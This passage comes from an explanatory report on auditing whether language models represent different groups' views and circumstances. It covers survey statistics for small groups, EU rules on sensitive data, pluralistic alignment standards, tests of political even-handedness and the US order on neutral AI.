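The labels helped, but the larger model without them did far better than the smaller model with them. Nobody has shown whether the benefit lasts in models of commercial size. Labels also can't replace missing text, since leaving a continent out of training made the model worse at predicting articles from there, with or without labels. Web addresses provided most of the benefit, so places whose sites have recognizable addresses might gain more.

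*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on feedback from liberal raters than from conservative raters, and 0.046 higher with white raters than with Black raters. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower with women's feedback than with men's. Feedback on one quality had no significant effect on the other. Changing the raters may therefore correct only the behaviour they rate, and it replaces one group's preferences with another's.

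**Naming the place** in the prompt has some of the largest measured effects, including the 34-point drop in GPT-4o's American English. But it also makes stories more alike and more stereotyped, as Veselovsky and colleagues found. They also tried pushing the model toward a culture by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. In one Gemma model, this raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. On a broader set of cultural questions, it achieved only 75% to 77%. The stories stayed more varied and less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

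A developer who adds the place automatically can create a new skew, as the image systems did with Finnish snow. Adding an instruction also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, telling the model which culture a question was about barely changed its accuracy, though the questions already named the country.

**Asking the user.** *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends asking for a location when the answer depends on local rules, as with tax or healthcare. If the user replies, this should help about as much as naming the place in the prompt. But each question adds work for the user, and the paper warns that newcomers and international students may not know the local terms they need. A developer could avoid the questions by having the system guess the country from clues. Miao and colleagues gave their models clues that included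 first names, such as Wei for China, but a system that relied on names would give the wrong tax date to a Wei who lives in Ohio.

A chatbot can also state its assumption with its answer, as in "30 June, if you mean Australia." The user can then correct the assumption if it is wrong.

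## Why representativeness is hard to measure

A model's answers can change with the format of a question, and the data on human views is uncertain too. An auditor needs reliable figures on a group's views to judge whether a model matches them, but such figures rarely exist for small groups.

### Small groups in ordinary surveys

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they support a policy. A group that makes up 2% of the population will supply about 20 of them. The margin of error for the group's answer is:

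margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share who say yes, *n* is the number of people in the sample who belong to the group, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. If 10 of the 20 say yes, the margin is about 22 percentage points, so the group's true support could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 members of the group, and a random survey would need about 19,000 respondents to include that many.

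An auditor can measure a model's answer almost exactly by asking the same question 10,000 times, but this doesn't narrow the estimate of the group's answer, which still spans 44 percentage points. A model that answers yes 30% of the time and one that answers yes 70% of the time would both fit that estimate.

Margins of error grow when an auditor combines attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The margins below apply to a figure near 50%.

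| Group | Patients | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| Women | 2,689 | 1.9 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 3.9 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | about 40 points |

The formula is unreliable for six people, but an exact calculation also gives a wide range. If a system is right for three of the six, its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. A dataset with the same mix of patients would need about 320,000 people to include 385 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity in this dataset had fewer than 25 patients.

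As the list of attributes grows, the number of groups soon exceeds the number of people in a survey. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a modest list for Europe of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which produces 2,592 groups without counting age. Even if every group were the same size, including 385 people from each would require about a million respondents.

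Some groups are too small to show a statistically significant disparity, however badly a system treats them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this *resolution limit* falls. If a lender rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 applicants, all rejected, for the result to be statistically significant. With the same chances as everyone else, 35 applicants would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35). If the lender rejects all 20 applicants from a smaller group, the figures alone are not enough to show discrimination.

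### How many outputs it takes to show absence

A group that ought to appear in 0.3% of a model's outputs will be missing from a sample of 100 about three times in four by chance. It will be missing from a sample of 1,000 only 5% of the time, so an auditor needs to see about 1,000 outputs without the group before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

This follows from a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that it never happens. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the highest plausible rate is:

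upper limit = 3/*n*

In the travel study by Qadri and colleagues, eight regions never came up in 280 replies. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1%, so any of the eight could have a true rate of up to one reply in 90. Whether that rate is too low depends on how often the region should appear. Western Africa has more than 5% of the world's people. If recommendations followed population, the chance of 280 replies without it would be less than one in a million. Micronesia has less than 0.01%, so by the same standard an auditor should expect it to be absent and can't learn anything from its absence.

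The rule assumes that the outputs are independent, but repeated replies to one prompt usually aren't, just like repeated runs of one medical case. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clusters of similar answers:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If 1,000 replies come from 50 prompts, with 20 replies each and a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 208 independent replies. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to 1.4%. Adding prompts would help more than adding replies to the same prompts. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of fictional workers in 41 occupations, checks for repetition directly. It reports the share of a model's profiles for each occupation that fall into the most common demographic category.

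### False alarms when an audit tests many groups

If an auditor looks for 100 groups in the same 1,000 outputs, and each group has an expected share of 0.3%, the auditor should expect about five groups to be missing by chance. Ordinary significance tests have the same problem. At the usual 5% level, testing 300 groups will produce about 15 false alarms even if the system treats every group identically.

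The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 300 groups, a result counts only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. To keep the same chance of detecting a gap of a given size, the auditor needs about 2.7 times as many people in each group.

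A milder remedy controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/300, the second with 0.05 × 2/300, and so on. They find the last *p*-value below its limit, then flag that group and every group before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged groups will be false alarms. *Generating the Modal Worker* uses this method across its comparisons of groups and models.

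The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and groups in an audit often overlap. Older women, for instance, count toward the results for women, older people and older women. Himmelreich and colleagues point to a method by John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, which resamples the data many times to calculate limits that hold for many groups at once.

Many audits skip significance tests and flag any gap above a fixed size, which is less reliable for both small and large groups. Ferrara and colleagues tried a 10-point threshold on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and repeated the analysis on 20 random splits of the data. One small group appeared to be treated unfairly in about half of the splits but not in the rest. On an income dataset, a large group's gap was too small to be flagged, despite strong evidence for it.

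*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A group with a 12-point gap and a plausible range of 4 to 20 scores 4. If the range is −10 to 34, the group scores 0. This prevents false alarms, but a group also scores 0 if it is too small to measure, so readers need to see the range as well.

### Who carries the burden of proof

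When there is too little data to tell whether a system serves every group well enough, an auditor still has to decide what to report. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules. An optimist assumes that the system does until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist assumes that it doesn't.

Suppose a system must be right at least 75% of the time for every group, and the auditor has 25 test cases from one group. Under the paper's formulas, the optimist would pass the system with as few as 15 of the 25 right, while the pessimist would require 22. With 1,000 cases, the two rules would require nearly the same share of correct answers.

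The optimist's rule lets a developer avoid a bad result by testing few people from a group, while the pessimist's rule gives a developer whose system works well a reason to collect more data to prove it. The pessimist's rule therefore seems better for a system that could do serious harm, but almost every system would fail if an auditor applied it to 2,592 groups.

Himmelreich and colleagues find a similar flaw in the measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed, which multiplies a group's gap by its size. A gap of 70 points scores 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%, so a developer who collected more data about a badly served minority would make the system look less fair.

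### Oversampling and poststratification

The most direct way to get better figures for a small group is to interview more of its members. If a pollster with a budget for 1,000 interviews uses 385 of them for the 2% group, the group's margin of error falls from 22 points to 5. The pollster then gives those people less weight in the national figure, so that they count for 2% of it. The national margin rises only modestly, from about 3.1 points to 3.9.

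This *oversampling* depends on the pollster being able to find the group. Without a list of members, the pollster may have to screen some 19,000 people to find 385. Oversampling also depends on the members the pollster reaches being similar to those they don't. Recruiting through a religious organization would reach plenty of believers but probably miss those who rarely attend services.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* uses a statistical model instead of extra interviews. The regression predicts answers from attributes such as age, region and education, using the whole sample. It then combines that prediction with the group's own answers:

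estimate = *w* × group's own average + (1 − *w*) × prediction, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

*k* is larger when answers vary a lot within groups and group averages are close to the regression's predictions. Suppose *k* is 25, 16 of a group's 20 respondents (80%) say yes, and the regression predicts 50%. Then *w* is 0.44 and the estimate is 63%. With 385 respondents and the same 80%, the estimate would be 78%, because the group's own answers would get nearly all the weight.

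Poststratification then weights each estimate by its subgroup's share of the population, as the tax office could do with its test results. If the estimates are 40% for the group's rural members and 70% for its urban ones, and the census shows that 70% of the group is rural, the estimate for the whole group is 49%.

Herlihy and colleagues tested a related form of regression on the diabetes data and on a set of speech recordings. The regression was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups. It contains a term for every combination of attributes, so the estimate for a group with enough data can still differ from the general pattern.

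These methods improve estimates by assuming that a small group's views are probably close to what everyone else's answers would predict. That assumption is reasonable on average, but an auditor is often looking for a group it doesn't fit. If support in the 2% group is really 80%, the estimate of 63% makes the group look more like the majority than it is. Poststratification also needs a count of the people in every combination, which the census may not have, and it cannot correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

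*Beyond Marginal Distributions* builds the reference answers for each subgroup using ordinary survey weights, which have a similar limitation. Pollsters usually design these weights to make the whole sample match the population, which doesn't guarantee that the 20 people from one group are typical of that group.

### Categories that do not match

Even a large sample is hard to use if its categories don't fit the people in it. The two American datasets that Ferrara and colleagues used divide people by race differently. COMPAS has "Hispanic" as a race, but the income dataset doesn't, so Hispanic people in it are spread across its race categories. The income dataset puts Asians and Pacific Islanders together, while COMPAS has no category that mentions Pacific Islanders. Both datasets have an "Other" category, but it covers different groups in each.

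Categories are even harder to compare between countries. Most people whom the British census counts as Asian have roots in South Asia, while the American category also includes large Chinese and Filipino populations. France's census doesn't ask about race at all. The divisions that matter for discrimination vary too. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Roma looking for housing in Hungary and people of North African descent looking for work in France. An American form would miss both groups, as well as caste in India.

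Some categories overlap. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zheng that lists "Male", "Female" and "LGBTQ" as genders. A gay man belongs in two of these categories, so a test that puts him in only one will wrongly leave him out of the other.

Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a catch-all category such as "Other". This category is a particular problem because the groups in it may have nothing in common except their small size. Its score can hide a failure in one group, as an overall average can.

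### Identities that people keep to themselves

Some people won't tell a pollster or an employer about their religion, health or sexual orientation, often with good reason. Suppose 5% of a population belongs to a group but only half of them disclose it, so a survey finds 2.5%. If the group also wrote 2.5% of a training corpus, its representation ratio would seem to be 1, when it is really 0.5. The people who disclose may also be younger than those who don't, or live where disclosure is safer, and interviewing more of them would not correct for that.

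Auditors sometimes guess the missing attribute from names, as Shieh and colleagues did with fictional characters. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) shows that better guesses about individuals can lead to worse conclusions about groups. It tested BISG, a standard method that estimates people's race from their surname and neighbourhood, on voters who had reported their own race. Adding an answer from Google's Gemini to a recalibrated version of BISG raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. But all the recalibrated versions that included a language model's answers gave more biased estimates of racial gaps in registration and age than the original BISG did.

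A program that infers people's attributes can misrepresent a group when its errors are related to what the auditor wants to measure. If it recognizes a group's older members more easily than its younger ones, it will make the group look older, even if it is right about most people. An auditor who infers an attribute should therefore check the program's accuracy and also compare the resulting group figures with self-reported data.

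### Variation within a group

A correct average for "Mexicans" or "women" can hide a lot of disagreement. A model can match a country's average without representing its people. The table illustrates this with invented percentages of support for a policy in three equally large age groups.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
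| Model B | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Both models match the national average exactly, but each is off by an average of 20 points per age group. Model A shows no differences between age groups, while Model B shows differences of the right size but between the wrong groups.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measure these failures separately. Their *accuracy* score is the closeness of the model's answers to each group's, *adaptability* compares the amount of variation between groups, and *structure* checks whether the same groups are similar or different in the model's answers as in the survey. They told models to answer as people of a given country, age, sex, education, employment and marital status, then compared the results with the World Values Survey on four questions. The tests covered steered responses from several open models and GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164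 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure only about 0.06, where 1 is perfect.

Some of that shortfall may be noise in the survey, because groups this narrow can contain few respondents. Auditors also need to read the structure and accuracy scores together, because the structure score compares only the distances between groups. A model that gave the young 80% support and the old 20% would get a perfect score for structure, although its accuracy would fall.

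When the same study trained models on Mexican survey answers, the models' average within Mexico moved closer to the real one, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their combined score for accuracy, adaptability and structure fell slightly, by 0.010. A developer who checked only the national average would have reported an improvement.

### Legal limits on sensitive data

Auditors often lack data on the groups they most want to check because the law restricts its collection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Only ordinary data protection rules apply to age, gender, nationality and income. Auditors can't reliably avoid the prohibition by guessing a sensitive attribute from a name, because the prohibition can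 also cover inferences.

The AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that provision and put a wider one, Article 4a, in its place. A provider of a high-risk system may now use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

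- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
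- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits and could shut some groups out of a service. According to the preamble, the exception applies before the main duties for high-risk systems do, so that providers can prepare. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

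A test of whether a hiring tool rejects Muslim applicants would probably qualify for the exception, but a study of why a chatbot recommends only European cities probably would not. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor. The duty to delete the data makes it harder to repeat the test on the same people after an update. Article 4a also creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

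Critics think the exception is too wide. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the new law weakens or complicates safeguards. The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also treats the change as problematic. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had named it a key concern in January 2026, when the law was still a proposal. The exception lets companies use data about people's health or religion without their consent, and a leak could do lasting harm. But without such data, nobody can measure whether a system fails disabled people or religious minorities. The rules may change again, since DLA Piper reported in July 2026 that a broader proposal on data and privacy was still in the legislative process.

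### A review of 211 studies

Researchers often leave out details readers need to judge a claim of representativeness. Sen and colleagues reviewed 211 studies of language models and demographic groups, available online before December 2024. Of these studies, 29% concluded that models are representative, 34% that they are partly representative, and 32% that they are not. The rest reached no conclusion.

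The analysis in the positive studies tended to be less detailed. 30% of them did not compare results across groups or subgroups, versus 10% of the negative studies. Among studies of race, 47% of the positive ones didn't report which racial categories they used, versus 9% of the negative ones. Only 22% of all the studies included any gender besides male and female.

The conclusions also varied with the target population, meaning the people whom a model was supposed to represent.

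| Target population | Studies | Concluded that models are representative |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied by the categories | 34 | 14% |
| Other countries or groups | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

The 75 studies that named no population made up 36% of the total but accounted for more than half of the positive conclusions. A claim that a model is representative cannot be checked unless it specifies the population.

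This doesn't show that vague reporting caused the positive results. Many of the studies with no stated population tested ways to reduce bias, and Sen and colleagues counted such a study as positive if its method worked. A model can become less biased without becoming representative of any particular group. The 11% for the whole world is one study out of nine. The pattern of missing details is better established. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, also found that the population of interest was often unspecified in 63 peer-reviewed studies that gave models a persona.

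### What a report should state

Sen and colleagues recommend that researchers name the target population, list every demographic category they used and give separate results for each. To deal with the other problems of measurement, an audit report should also state:

- how it learned each person's group (from the person, from records or by inference), and how many people declined to say
- which groups it merged, and who is in "other"
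- the number of people or test cases in each group, with a margin of error
- how many groups it tested, including those with unremarkable results, and how it corrected for the number of tests
- for any group it calls absent, the expected share, the number of outputs and the number of different prompts
- which figures come from a regression, and how far they differ from the group's own average
- which groups were too small to judge

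Such a report on the tax office's chatbot might read: "We tested questions from 120 taxpayers who told us they live abroad. The chatbot answered 52% correctly, with a margin of error of 9 points. Only 14 people told us they were recently widowed, so we don't know how well it serves them."

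## Which population a default should be compared with

Better surveys can show what each group thinks or how it lives, but not which group a model's default should match. The choice of group can reverse an audit's result, and could reverse LocQA's finding that models favour large countries. An auditor therefore needs a *target*, meaning the answers that would count as unbiased, and there are several competing standards for setting one.

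### One question under five standards

Suppose 70% of a country's people celebrate their main family holiday in December, 25% in April and 5% in September. People from all three groups ask a chatbot "When is the big family holiday?" in proportion to their numbers. The April group lives in its own region, but the September group lives among the December group, so a user's location doesn't reveal whether they belong to the September group. The last four columns show how many people would see their own holiday in the reply.

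| Standard | What the model does | December group | April group | September group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match population shares | Names December in 70% of replies, April in 25% and September in 5% | 70% | 25% | 5% | 55.5% |
| Give groups equal space | Names each month in a third of replies | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Present every reasonable view | Lists all three months every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
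| Follow the user's locale | Names the usual month for the user's region | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Ask the user | Asks which holiday the person means | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, if they all reply |

If "December" works for 70% of people and two other answers work for 25% and 5%, a model that gives the three answers in those proportions will work for only 55.5% of people on average (0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05²). A model that always says "December" will work for 70%. Representative replies are useful to a researcher who reads all of them, but each user normally reads only one.

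In a longer reply, the model can divide the space among all three instead. If it divided 200 words by population share, December would get 140, April 50 and September 10. If it divided them equally, each would get about 67. Ten words are enough to give the September date, but not to describe what people do that day.

The auditor's conclusion also depends on the standard. If a model names the three months equally often, September's representation ratio is 1 when the target is equal space for each month and 6.7 when the target is population shares.

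Listing every holiday is practical when there are three, but not when there are hundreds. It also requires a rule for which holidays to include, and a rule that each must be supported by 10% of the population would remove September from the list.

Asking makes the user send an extra message. Out of 1,000 people, 700 would have got the right answer from a model that always said "December", so asking everyone delays those 700 in order to help the other 300. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least 3.3 times as bad as an extra question (1 ÷ 0.3). A missed tax deadline is easily that bad, but the wrong holiday in a bedtime story probably isn't. Some people will also give up instead of replying.

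OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines some of these approaches. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the latest version has several new pages on using a person's context and history without overgeneralizing from them. It also calls for clarifying questions when needed.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers often discuss these standards in terms from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They describe three ways in which a model can be *pluralistic*, or able to represent varied values and perspectives:

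- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when the prompt or setting calls for it. Following the user's locale and asking the user are both ways to choose that perspective.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

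Equal space for each group doesn't match any of the three, although it is close to the standard LocQA uses.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customized writing, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population, such as in a trial run of a survey. They doubt that a general assistant has an obvious target population, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

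*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also asks whether the population should be global users, local communities, experts or historically marginalized groups, and argues that existing opinion partly reflects inequality. For example, if a government punishes people for defending a minority, surveys will find few defenders, and a model that matches the surveys will reproduce the effect of the punishment.

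Overton pluralism also depends on a choice of population, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for answers, grouping similar ones, then polling again to see which have enough support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tests that build the list of reasonable views differently. OvertonBench relies on people's explicit judgements, while WildSCOPE takes claims from public discussions. A test can only check whether a model covers the views its method found, so the paper recommends recording who judged each view reasonable. If the judges in the holiday example all came from the December group, September might be left off the list, and a model that omitted it would get full marks.

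### When the majority is wrong

Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA, which compares models with American polls, as a probe and warned against indiscriminately optimizing models for it. Matching a group's opinions more closely may be undesirable, for instance if the group holds racist views.

Majorities can also be wrong about facts. If 60% of a country's people believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matched the population would repeat this mistake in six replies out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that distributional pluralism can spread common but harmful opinions, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers.

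Sorensen and colleagues' definitions don't fully solve the problem. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, so popularity alone can make an answer reasonable. An answer counts as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people, across various backgrounds, would agree with it, but such a majority can be mistaken. A developer would have to put evidence ahead of popularity when the two conflict, and add a separate rule for harmful views. The researchers allow for such restrictions.

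The objection is that this gives a few companies the power to decide which of the public's views are acceptable. OpenAI accepts in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. That is a good reason to consult the public, but the developer still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and how much support a view needs. Publishing those choices would at least let outsiders dispute them.

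### Why one default cannot match two groups that disagree

Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B support a policy. The table shows how three possible defaults score on the OpinionQA formula. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 1 minus the gap between the model's share of "yes" answers and the group's.

| Model says yes | Match with A | Match with B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
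| 50% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% of the time | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The two groups are 0.6 apart, so the model's distances from them must add up to at least 0.6. Between 20% and 80%, moving the default closer to one group moves it away from the other by the same amount, while a default outside that range could move closer to both. More data or training can't lower the 0.6 minimum as long as everyone gets the same default. Steered responses don't have this limit because the model can answer each group differently.

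An average score isn't a fair way to choose the default. If A makes up 60% of the population, 56% of all people support the policy. A model that answers yes 56% of the time matches the population, and its average score, weighted by group size, is 0.71. A model that copies A scores 0.76. A developer who maximized this average would adopt the larger group's answers entirely, even if that group had only a slight majority.

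### Asking the public to set the target

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a research model to follow it. About half of the ideas in that constitution overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time.

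The voters fell into two groups of opinion, and the researchers favoured rules that both groups supported. That produced a constitution many people could accept, but it left out some of the questions on which the groups disagreed most, which are the hardest to choose a default for.

The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution that gives more of the reasoning behind them.

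OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, covered more countries. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

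These participants were a poor sample of the world. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, so Americans had a representation ratio of about 8. All of them had to read English. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and the 80% depends on how one of its models interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. Researchers and AI models drafted the changes from people's rankings and comments, but did not take the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that future work could define several defaults.

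*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the version dated 29 October 2026, describes a reorganization of the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. This commits OpenAI to keep listening to the public but does not give the public a vote on what the Spec says.

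### Tests of political even-handedness

Companies also set their own targets for political questions. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says ChatGPT should be objective by default and help users explore multiple perspectives. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes a similar aim and a test for it. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political sides. An AI judge checks whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

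| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

All of these models now have successors. The comparison was also uneven, because Claude had a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, but its verdicts matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, so bias toward Claude probably doesn't explain much of the ranking.

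For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The models' replies were less objective on emotionally charged liberal questions than on emotionally charged conservative ones.

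OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, the rate among political replies could be as high as 1%.

Anthropic's test treats two opposing sides equally, however many people support each, so it can't detect neglect of a view that neither side holds. Both tests focus on American politics, although OpenAI reports early signs that the five faults it tests for apply elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

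### The US order on neutral AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

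*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must address both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must provide basic documents, such as a model card, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

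Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, drafted a purchasing clause that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to, partly over its use of "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective on factual questions. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

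The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later the Pentagon issued contract templates that keep the order's principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the accompanying memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

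The order's two principles don't specify which population or range of views to use when judging neutrality. The ban on encoding judgements also covers only what developers do intentionally. A secular or American slant that built up unintentionally from web pages and raters' choices would probably not break that rule, so a model could comply with the ban and still do badly in a perspective audit.

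### Facts, experience and opinion

The right comparison depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What to compare the default with |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | Do antibiotics cure colds? | The evidence, whatever most people believe |
| A different answer for each place or group | When does the tax year end? | The facts for each place or group |
| No agreed answer | Should the country admit more immigrants? | A stated standard, such as every reasonable view |

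Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish factual questions from contested ones. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI's test penalizes one-sided replies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. But people disagree about which questions are contested, which may be why criticism of conspiracy theories was a point of conflict in OpenAI's survey.

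It is reasonable to demand that a model represent people's experience, because facts about different people can all be true at once. Australia's tax year ends on 30 June, for example, and a model can tell an Australian this without giving an American a worse answer. An auditor can check the date against published law without deciding whose tax year is best.

Opinions compete with one another. A default that favours more immigration presents that view to people who reject it and may persuade some of them, so each side has a stake in what the other hears. A developer can't satisfy both sides just by reporting their beliefs accurately, because it still has to decide how much space to give each one.

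Some questions combine experience and opinion. Australia's national holiday, officially called Australia Day, falls on 26 January, the anniversary of the arrival of a British fleet in 1788. Many Indigenous Australians call it Invasion Day. An auditor can require a model asked about Australian holidays to get the date right and recognize both names. Whether the country should celebrate on that day is a matter of opinion.
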